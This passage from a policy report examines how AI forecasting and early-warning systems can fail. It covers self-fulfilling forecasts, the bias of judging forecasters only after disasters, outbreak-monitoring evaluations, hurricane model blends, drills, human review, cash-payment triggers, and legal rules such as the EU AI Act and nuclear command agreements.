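With the weaker response, the forecast settles at s/(1 − β), or 40 per cent. It is then accurate, but only because people keep acting on it. If an official takes 40 per cent to mean moderate danger and cancels the vaccination campaign, the risk rises to 60 per cent. With the stronger response, the forecast never settles. Everyone prepares and nothing happens. After training on that outcome, the model forecasts no danger, and nobody prepares in the next round.

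A forecast that a bank will fail can cause a run, which makes failure more likely. Suppose a bank's underlying risk of failure is 10 per cent, and each percentage point in the published forecast adds half a point to that risk. If the forecast is repeatedly updated to match the risk, it climbs to 20 per cent and stays there. It looks accurate because the observed failure rate includes the failures that the forecast itself causes.

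Hardt proves that developers can stop the swings by adding a penalty that pulls every forecast towards zero. When β = −1, a penalty of 1 makes the forecast settle at 20 per cent. But the actual rate is then 40 per cent, so the steady forecast understates the danger by half. If people in every district responded equally strongly, the forecasts would still rank the districts correctly, which may be enough for deciding where to send vaccines first.

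An agency can also use two rounds of retraining to estimate how strongly people respond. In the first example, the forecast fell by 30 points and then rose by 15, which gives β = −0.5 and an underlying risk of 60 per cent. This calculation requires reliable outcome rates for each round and a public that responds the same way in both. A survey of the field, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes models in which inaccurate predictions reduce trust and so weaken the response. No agency could measure reliable outcome rates for each round if the disaster happens only once a decade.

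### Judging forecasters only after disasters

Evaluations of forecasts need to include the quiet years, even though having so few disasters on record makes it tempting to focus on the disasters alone. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that if people judge forecasts only when a catastrophe has occurred, the best strategy is to predict catastrophe all the time.

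A simulation generated 10,000 observations, each from a bell curve whose average changed from case to case. One forecaster knew the current average, another knew only the long-run average, and a third, the "extremist", knew the current average but added 2.5 to it every time.

| Forecaster | Average squared error, all cases | Average squared error, largest 5% of cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knows the current average | 0.67 | 2.12 |
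| Knows only the long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster across all cases, with ten times the error of the best, but ranks first on the most extreme cases, which are the ones that get into the news.

Real forecasters face this kind of judgment. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press celebrated economists who had predicted it. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public about the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people. The scientists were acquitted three years later. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that forecasters can exaggerate without penalty in quiet times, since nobody evaluates the forecast unless the disaster comes.

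A company selling a warning model can make it look more reliable than it is, without lying, by listing the famines it predicted and leaving out its false alarms. Developers can also mislead themselves by choosing whichever version of a model does best on a list of past disasters. This favours the version that raises the most alarms, since a program that raised one every day would score 100 per cent.

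To avoid this, an agency can score every period, including those in which nothing happened. It can also group cases by what the model forecast instead of by what occurred. For probability forecasts, Lerch and colleagues recommend scoring rules that give extra weight to extremes but still give forecasters their best average score when they report the probability they actually believe. Zhang and colleagues used the first two methods. They checked cases in which both models had forecast a record, and they also counted false alarms. At the same share of records detected, the physics-based model raised fewer false alarms than the AI models, so its advantage did not come simply from forecasting extremes more often.

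### What the Robert Koch Institute could measure

The institute's evaluation of EIOS tested a working system on ordinary days. Seven current and recent analysts rated the relevance of 12 attributes from published guidelines. The team kept timeliness, sensitivity, completeness, usefulness, positive predictive value, flexibility and simplicity. It dropped others, including stability and validity (freedom from hoaxes), so the evaluation did not test how EIOS copes with outages or planted stories.

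For ten working days in July 2023, the analyst on duty screened the usual 56 sources each morning, along with restricted channels such as the European Union's alert system. At the same time, an evaluator screened a much larger set of EIOS sources. The team reported 20 signals to the government in those two weeks.

| | Usual 56 sources | More than 1,000 sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Articles to screen | 1,138 | 35,546 |
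| Signals present on the day of screening | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| 95% confidence interval for sensitivity | 53% to 88% | 58% to 92% |
| Signals per 1,000 articles | 13.2 | 0.5 |

The larger set of sources contained one more signal and was typically half a day faster, but it added 34,408 articles to read. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues reasonably conclude that the short list suits a small team. The larger set could become the better choice if a language model could read the articles cheaply and reliably pick out the 16 relevant signals. But with only 20 signals, the confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so the test cannot establish that more sources improve sensitivity.

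The greater difficulty is that the 20 signals were ones the team itself had reported, so a threat that nobody at the institute noticed does not count as a miss. The researchers acknowledge this and expect that a different benchmark would have given a lower figure. Ganser and colleagues used laboratory records as their benchmark and found that news monitoring detected only 9 per cent of flu outbreaks on time. The institute's test also counted a signal as captured if any article in the set mentioned it, even if the screener missed it.

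Between February and August 2023, the team reported 223 signals, and the weekly teleconference of German health authorities discussed 27 of them. The teleconference also discussed nine other international signals that the team had not reported, which gives a hint of what it may have overlooked. These may not all be misses, because the teleconference has its own criteria, but counting misses requires this kind of outside list.

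The analysts found EIOS easy to use for detection, and five of the six in a workshop agreed that it gives early notice of threats. Only two agreed that its signals lead to public health action, partly because the participants disagreed about what counts as action. This is the best evaluation of EIOS in daily use, but it describes the previous version. WHO had already launched EIOS 2.0, with new AI features, by the time the evaluation appeared in February 2026.

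### What forecasting contests show about rare catastrophes

Forecasting contests leave no misses unknown, because the organisers choose the questions in advance and record every answer. On Metaculus, teams of AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. A 20-point gap means that the bots' probability was typically 18 per cent lower than the professionals', and a 0.26-point gap means that it was 0.3 per cent lower.

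Individual professionals still took the top four places in that comparison. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone, and AI held five of the top ten places. AFP later reported that AI systems had finished first and second.

Another benchmark gives a similar result. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, but the objection is fair, and the institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time. The objection does not apply to Metaculus,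 where people and bots compete on current questions.

A ministry can get AI forecasts on demand that are about as good as those of the best human forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that hiring a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. AI forecasts are a real improvement in risk sensing for questions such as whether a ceasefire will last until March.

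The contests test skill at answering questions that somebody has already written, while the Robert Koch analysts have to notice threats that nobody has asked about. The contest questions also concern fairly common events. In the spring 2026 round, typical questions were about Tesla's quarterly deliveries or the price of petrol, and a third of the yes-or-no questions resolved "yes".

A forecasting contest can easily reward the wrong forecaster when the events are rare. Forecasters who understate the risks tend to win in quiet years, although extremists look best after a disaster. Suppose that each of 50 catastrophes has a 1 per cent chance of happening this year. One forecaster correctly says 1 per cent each time, and another says 0.1 per cent. Under Metaculus's formula, the second forecaster gains 0.9 points on the first whenever a catastrophe fails to happen and loses 230 points when one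 does. But there is a 61 per cent chance that none of the 50 will happen, in which case the second forecaster wins despite understating every risk tenfold.

Good average results can also conceal weak ones on a particular subject. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of prediction markets, warns that pooling subjects can hide large differences in how well forecast probabilities match outcomes. A data set compiled today also contains too many events that happened, because a question such as "Will this happen before 2030?" can close early only if the answer is yes. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) found that including 35 such early closures on Metaculus raised the apparent frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points. An error of that size hardly matters for an event with a 40 per cent chance, but it is larger than a 1 per cent risk itself.

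Forecasts of the largest catastrophes may never have an outcome to check them against. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament on risks such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, superforecasters gave much lower probabilities of catastrophe than specialists did. The institute's research director discusses the tournament in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Superforecasters have a better record on ordinary questions, but specialists know more about the particular dangers, and no outcome so far can show which group is closer to the truth.

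More benign unprecedented events have surprised good forecasters. Alexander writes that in summer 2026 top forecasters, both human and AI, saw only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics, within the year, and that AI did solve one. A single surprise proves little, because events with a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in twenty, but Alexander reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

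Warning agencies also need conditional forecasts, which these contests rarely test. Because people react to warnings, an agency has to know how likely a famine is if nobody sends food, and how likely it is if somebody does. About a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Newer systems have probably improved, but the institute is still preparing a better measurement. It is also testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play again to see the effect.

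## Safeguards and what each one costs

An agency can limit the harm from missed disasters even if it does not know how often its system will miss them. Every safeguard has a drawback, usually lower accuracy or a need for more time or staff.

### The National Hurricane Center's blend

Hurricane forecasting is the best-documented example of independent channels in daily use. During a storm, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center compare physics-based models, AI models and "consensus aids" (programs that combine several models). Every six hours, they issue one official forecast of the storm's path and strength. If one model fails or goes offline, they still have the others.

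The National Hurricane Center (NHC) first used the new AI weather models in its operational forecasts in 2025, after testing them with its partners. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that AI and physics-based models make different types of errors, which helps forecasters see the range of possible outcomes.

*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared the average errors of the official forecast with those of the models on the same Atlantic storms in 2025.

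| Forecast | Path, two days ahead | Path, five days ahead | Wind speed, two days ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official forecast | 91 km | 312 km | 24 km/h |
| Google DeepMind's AI model | 77 km | 321 km | 23 km/h |
| HCCA, a consensus aid | 97 km | 301 km | 28 km/h |
| European physics-based model | 121 km | 323 km | 45 km/h |
| US physics-based model (GFS) | 146 km | 671 km | 37 km/h |

The official forecast's average path error was 19 per cent larger than that of DeepMind's model two days ahead and slightly smaller five days ahead, though the five-day comparison rests on only 59 forecasts. The official forecast did not surpass every individual model for Atlantic paths up to four days ahead in 2025, contrary to what Hogsett says. The gap grew in 2026, and by early September DeepMind's model was up to 30 per cent more accurate than the official path forecast five days ahead, according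 to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

The centre knowingly accepts some loss of accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. A model's forecast can swing back and forth every six hours, while forecasters wait to see whether a shift is real before they follow it. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average path error, but its early forecasts jumped around. The official forecast moved gradually east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, thought the official forecast had found the right track sooner. A county that orders an evacuation after one forecast and cancels it after the next pays for both decisions. But software could also smooth successive AI forecasts, so steadiness alone is not a reason to keep people in the process.

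A better reason is that people can use the part of a model that works. In 2025 the European centre's AI model was about as good as DeepMind's at forecasting a storm's path, but its forecasts of strength were worse than a simple estimate from past storms. Forecasters who also had other models could use its path forecasts and ignore its strength forecasts. In August 2026 the European centre introduced a correction that cut the error in strength by a factor of three in tests on 2025 storms, but so far it applies only to the single forecast, not the ensemble.

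The blend also costs money, because the physics-based models need supercomputers. Whether they still improve accuracy depends on how much their errors overlap with the AI model's. If neither model has a consistent bias, adding the weaker one with a suitable weight reduces the average squared error only when

ρ < σ₁ / σ₂

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, σ₁ is the better model's typical error and σ₂ is the weaker one's. For DeepMind's model and GFS two days ahead, the limit is 77/146, or 0.53. As AI models improve, the limit falls, and a physics-based model adds less to the forecast of an ordinary storm. The case for paying for it will then depend more and more on outages and on storms unlike any in the training data, neither of which has much effect on a season's average score.

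### Drills

A backup that nobody has practised using may not work when it is needed. The most direct test is to switch the AI off and make the forecast without it. In the earlier example of a flood agency whose old method misses 30 floods in 100 alone and 3 in 100 alongside AI, one day a month without AI would add about 0.9 misses per 100 floods. The agency could avoid nearly all of these extra misses by leaving the AI running where the forecasters can't see it and showing them its forecast before any warning is due. Scoring their unaided forecasts each year would also reveal any loss of skill. But hiding the forecast does not show whether other equipment depends on the same supplier. To find that out, the agency has to disconnect the supplier, preferably in a dry month.

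The invented outbreak reports used to test software can also show whether analysts are still paying attention, if a supervisor records which ones they pick up. This gives analysts practice with an event they might otherwise see once in several years. However, test data can get into the live system, as happened at NORAD in 1979, and analysts may come to expect tests. If a supervisor plants 50 reports in a year with one real outbreak, 98 per cent of the convincing reports are false. Analysts therefore need to treat each one as real until the supervisor reveals the test, which has to happen before a warning is sent outside the organisation.

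There is little published evidence on drills for AI warning systems. The closest example is an exercise run by the UN's humanitarian coordination office, OCHA, in the Philippines in September 2022. A machine-learning model there triggers the release of emergency money before a typhoon, and officials had recommended an exercise after the scheme nearly paid out in 2021. OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Simulation Exercise 2022* shows participants queuing at a payment office in Surigao City. Agencies rehearsed reading the model's output and getting cash to people, but the exercise could not show whether the model would detect the next dangerous typhoon.

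### Human review that can change the outcome

Many institutions promise to require a person's approval for whatever the AI proposes. That approval is nominal if the reviewer sees only the AI's summary, has two minutes to read it, and must explain a refusal but not an approval. To catch errors, the reviewer needs the original sources, enough time to read them, the authority to refuse, and someone to appeal to if a superior insists. In the Chinese ship case, officials stopped the boarding only after they checked what the finished report was based on.

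The main burden of human review is the time it takes. If a monitoring centre receives 200 alerts a day and a proper check takes 15 minutes, an analyst on an eight-hour shift can check 32 of them. Checking all 200 would take 50 hours, or more than six analysts. An agency with one analyst can either raise its alert threshold or accept that most alerts will be approved without a proper check. It can test how carefully its reviewers are checking by planting errors among the summaries and counting how many they reject.

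Reviewers also need to know when AI was involved. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, wants US leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, worries that AI output from an unrelated office could pass through several reports and reach nuclear planners unlabeled. Disclosure takes little effort, but if nearly every document carries the same label, readers will stop noticing it.

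Approval rules usually apply only to alarms the software raises. If reviewers can block false alarms but cannot add warnings the software missed, the system issues fewer warnings. The Canadian network's Alerts, for example, nearly stopped after managers added an approval step. To reduce misses, someone must be free to issue a warning when the software has not.

Hurricane forecasters have that freedom and seem to use it well. Cangialosi and colleagues examined rapid intensification, a rise in a storm's winds of at least 56 km/h within 24 hours. For 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts detected a larger share of these episodes than any of the models in the comparison. They also had a better critical success index, which is

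hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

The comparison covered only storms that intensified rapidly at some point, which favours forecasters who readily predict rapid intensification. Most of the seasons it covered were also before the centre used the new AI models. It is good evidence that experts can add to what older models detect, but weaker evidence that they can add to what the latest AI detects.

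### Money that a forecast releases

Officials sometimes believe a warning and still hesitate, as donors did in Somalia. Review cannot help in these cases, but an agreed trigger avoids the delay because agencies have already decided how strong a forecast must be, who will receive help and who will pay.

Researchers have tested the benefits of early aid with randomised trials. Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Action for Floods*, assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive the same cash either around the time of a flood or later. Humphrey and Kurtz (2026), in *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?*, compare these results with those from other countries.

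| Place and hazard | Cash per household | What researchers compared | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nepal, floods | $115 | Payment within days of the flood peak or about six weeks after it | Better food security and wellbeing at first, no difference later |
| Bangladesh, floods | $41 | Payment two days before the peak or a month after it | The same |
| North-east Nigeria, floods | $400 | Payment before or after the flood | Similar food consumption, but more households protected homes and belongings |
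| Somalia, drought | $210 | One payment or three monthly instalments | Only the single payment significantly reduced livestock losses |

Early cash brought modest gains in Nepal and Bangladesh. Soon after the flood, households that had received it were 4.2 percentage points more likely to have an acceptable diet, and their average food score was 2.4 per cent higher. They also reported less depression and greater satisfaction with life. Once the other villages received their money, the two groups looked alike. Christian and colleagues count this as an overall gain, since families were better off for several weeks and no worse off afterwards.

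Early cash helps more when it lets people save something they would otherwise lose permanently. In Mongolia, receiving $236 before an extreme winter helped poorer herders avoid losing large numbers of animals. *Acting before disaster strikes* (Burke, Balana and Clingain) also found that early cash in Nigeria increased investment in productive assets. *The importance of being early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026), a separate study in Bangladesh, found that households that received money five days before the expected flood peak lost fewer assets and were still better off three months later. But in Niger, where drought came on slowly alongside insecurity and crop pests, early cash improved food security without protecting livelihoods any better than later aid.

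The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) calculated benefits of up to three dollars for every dollar spent, according to Anticipation Hub's *An approach that works*. The FAO was assessing its own programmes.

The flood forecasts in the Nepal and Bangladesh trials came from conventional models, but early cash helps families in the same way whichever model triggers it, so that result carries over to AI. However, the trials did not test what happens when the forecast is wrong. Christian and colleagues chose the recipients in both groups in advance, and the floods did arrive, so the researchers could not measure the losses from paying villages that stayed dry or overlooking villages that flooded.

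### When the trigger's model is wrong

The Philippine scheme has had both a failure and a success. A data team at the Netherlands Red Cross, called 510, built its model using about 40 predictors and data from more than 60 past typhoons, according to UNDRR's *Impact-based forecasting for anticipatory action to typhoons in the Philippines*. The model uses the European centre's forecasts of a typhoon's path to estimate how many houses the storm will destroy in each municipality. Under the plan the UN adopted in September 2021, a forecast of severe damage to at least 5,000 homes would release up to $7.5 million.

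Three months later, Typhoon Rai damaged 1.9 million homes, but the trigger did not release the money. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Peer review of 510's typhoon model and its use in the Philippines* explains that the winds strengthened sharply less than 24 hours before landfall. The weather forecasts had not predicted this, so the model received the wrong input. Outside reviewers noted that the same thing had happened with Typhoon Goni in 2020 and that the plan did not allow for it.

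In November 2025 the same model worked as intended before Super Typhoon Uwan. Its forecast passed the threshold four days before the predicted landfall, and the World Food Programme began paying $73 per family that day. The payments reached 210,000 people and cost $3.1 million, according to its report *Anticipatory Action to mitigate the impacts of Super Typhoon Uwan*. This shows that the money can arrive in time, but not how much damage it prevented.

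A trigger makes the model's errors matter more because nobody compensates for them. In a hypothetical case, officials act on half of a model's correct warnings but also, using other information, on 40 per cent of the typhoons it misses. The table shows the share of typhoons for which help arrives early under three arrangements.

| Who decides | Model detects 70% of typhoons | Model detects 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
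| Officials, case by case | 47% | 46% |
| The trigger alone | 70% | 60% |
| The trigger, with officials free to act when it is silent | 82% | 76% |

The trigger alone does much better than hesitant officials. But if the model gets worse by ten percentage points, the trigger's result drops by all ten, while the officials' result drops by only one. Letting officials add a payment, but not block one, gives the best result in both columns. This rule also leads to more payments before storms that turn out to be harmless, and to some political pressure to declare an emergency. A needless cash payment still helps a poor family, so the rule suits cash payments better than evacuation orders.

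A drought in Malawi shows what can happen without a quick way to override the model. For the 2015/16 season, the government paid a $4.7 million premium for insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union body. Payouts depended on a conventional model that used satellite rainfall data to estimate how many people a drought had affected. The estimate was 20,594, too few for a payout, according to Climate Home News' *G7-backed insurance ‘too little, too late’ for Malawi drought, report finds*. The World Food Programme estimated that 6.5 million people were going hungry.

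The rainfall data were correct. According to African Risk Capacity (2016), field surveys showed that many farmers had switched to maize that ripens in 90 days, while the model assumed a variety that takes 120 to 140. With the right crop in the model, the estimate rose to about two million people. The insurer agreed to pay $8.1 million, but the announcement came in November, seven months after Malawi had declared an emergency. The payout was about 2 per cent of what the government expected the response to cost. An AI model trained on harvests of the older maize could make the same mistake. The government won its case because it had its own count of hungry people, which is one more reason to keep an independent channel.

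### Published scores, incident reports and a named recipient

A published record lets outsiders find weaknesses that an agency might prefer to overlook. The Hurricane Center publishes the errors in both its own forecasts and DeepMind's, even when its own staff did worse, so anyone can compare them. It also reports its results against official targets. In 2025 it narrowly missed its Atlantic target for path forecasts two days ahead and missed its wind speed target by more, with an average error of 13.7 knots against a target of 10.

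To tell a bad forecaster from a difficult year, the centre also calculates skill, the percentage by which a forecast improves on a simple baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline forecast for wind speed uses little more than the storm's recent behaviour and the history of past storms. Its two-day error rose from 16.5 knots in 2020–24 to 23.1 in 2025 because the storms were harder to predict. The official forecast's error also grew, by more than a third, but its skill relative to the baseline rose slightly, from 39 to 41 per cent. An agency that published only the raw error would have seemed to be getting worse, and one that adopted a new AI model in an easy year could credit the model with an improvement that came from the weather.

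Average scores reveal little about rare failures, so incident reports are needed to understand them. On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert, the automatic earthquake warning system on the US West Coast, told people to expect shaking from a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that had not happened. Less than six weeks later, the US Geological Survey explained the causes in *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). The system had received false readings from five seismometers, three because of faulty communications with Reno, one because of a broken instrument, and one because of local noise in a town. The software's safeguards against such signals were insufficient. The explanation does not involve a learned model, but an AI system that used the same five readings could have made the same error.

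Six days after the false alert, before this explanation was available, members of Congress wrote to ask how the agency decides when to send alerts (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025). The incident also appears in the AI Incident Database, a public archive that depends on voluntary submissions. The Chinese ship case, by contrast, became public only through anonymous sources. An agency that expects only blame will report fewer faults, and other agencies will not learn from the ones it leaves out.

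A named official must also be responsible for answering each warning, with a deadline for the reply and a rule for what happens if none comes, such as passing the warning to the next person on the list. In Canada, no team had clear responsibility for a disease of unknown origin. The drawback is that the official may act on every warning to avoid blame. Inquiries can reduce this by judging the decision against the probability in the warning instead of the outcome. Officials also need the resources to act. According to a UN draft that Jessop and colleagues saw, fewer than half of the people who received a warning in poorer countries were able to act on it, compared with three-quarters in upper-middle-income countries.

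### What laws and governments require

Most of these safeguards are voluntary. The UN report on AI in early warning, which UNDRR wrote with the World Meteorological Organization, the International Telecommunication Union and the Red Cross federation, makes recommendations that governments can ignore without penalty. These include national focal points for AI, human oversight of life-safety decisions, clear accountability frameworks and government maintenance of the instruments that AI depends on.

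The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. The annex that lists high-risk uses omits most early warning. The table applies the annex's wording to some common systems.

| System | High-risk under the annex? |
| --- | --- |
| Software that classifies emergency calls or decides which ambulance goes first | Yes |
| Safety component in road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | Yes |
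| Model that decides whether a person qualifies for public disaster aid | Probably |
| Public weather or flood forecast | Not listed |
| Software that searches the news for outbreaks | Not listed |
| System used only for military warning | Outside the Act |

The EU AI Act therefore covers an AI system that sends fire engines to a flood, but generally not the one that forecasts it. A flood model that controls a water company's equipment is one borderline case. The European Commission counts an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk because it has a direct safety function. Putting a person in charge does not take a system off the high-risk list, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines.

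For high-risk systems, the Act requires human oversight close to the kind that works. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Providers must also report serious incidents. But the EU has postponed these duties for the listed uses, which include software that ranks emergency calls, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* gives the same new date.

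In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower, non-binding agreement that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan welcomes it but argues that it doesn't address the larger problem of AI shaping what leaders believe is happening. A president could make the decision personally, as agreed, but base it on a false warning written by software.

Governments have come close to covering this. In a 2022 UN paper, France, Britain and the United States promised to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, but the paper does not mention AI. An American draft declaration on military AI contained similar wording, but the final version dropped it. A promise about how decisions are informed would be hard to verify, because outsiders cannot see which analysts used a chatbot. A state could still adopt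 Shanahan's disclosure rule for its own staff without waiting for a treaty.

### When a check takes too long

Human checks can also lead to deaths, because some warnings are useful only if they arrive within seconds. When a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off northern California in December 2024, ShakeAlert produced its first estimate after 15 seconds, according to *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (2026). Strong shaking travels at roughly 3.5 kilometres per second, so by then it had spread about 50 kilometres. If a seismologist had taken another 30 seconds to approve the alert, the shaking would have reached everyone within about 160 kilometres of the source, the people who most need the warning, before the alert did.

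The first estimate was also far too low, at magnitude 5.6, so faster warnings are less accurate. But a few false earthquake alerts are acceptable in exchange for timely warnings, because a false alert mostly just makes people take cover for a minute. ShakeAlert's operations leader told KQED that the December 2025 alert was the first completely false one of its kind.

A simple comparison shows when a human check is worth the delay. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, c the share of false alarms the check would stop, and C the cost of acting on a false one. Let D be the average extra loss when the alarm is real, either because the check delays the response or because the reviewer wrongly rejects the alarm. The check is worthwhile when

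(1 − p) × c × C > p × D

If an evacuation costs $1 million, an alarm has an 8 per cent chance of being real, and a reviewer stops 80 per cent of false alarms, then review saves money on average unless it adds more than $9.2 million to the loss in a real disaster. Responding to an earthquake alert costs little, but delaying the alert for review can add a lot to the loss, so it should go out automatically.

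People can still exercise judgment before and after such an alert. Seismologists can decide in advance what evidence the software needs, and engineers can make it treat stations that share a communications link as one source. In the Nevada case, that would have reduced five apparently independent sources to three. This check takes a fraction of a second. The US Geological Survey is changing how its software handles false triggers and says it will keep the requirement for very fast alerts.

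Most hazards leave more time for human judgment than earthquakes do. The Hurricane Center issues hurricane warnings about 36 hours before dangerous winds arrive. It releases its forecast three hours after the cycle begins, and part of that is spent waiting for data, so human judgment takes at most a twelfth of the available time. Peru's glacial lakes leave only 15 to 20 minutes, so a five-minute check would take a quarter to a third of the time.

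The objection is strongest where people have been slow without checking anything. In Valencia, the alert to phones went out more than 12 hours after the highest rain warning. If a rule had sent the alert automatically unless a named official stopped it within half an hour, the alert would have reached people long before the water did, but such a rule would also produce more false alarms.

A short deadline alone does not justify removing people from the decision. Acting on a false nuclear warning would do so much harm that almost any useful check is worth the delay. In 1979, for example, the officers' calls to the sensor sites were worth the time they took.
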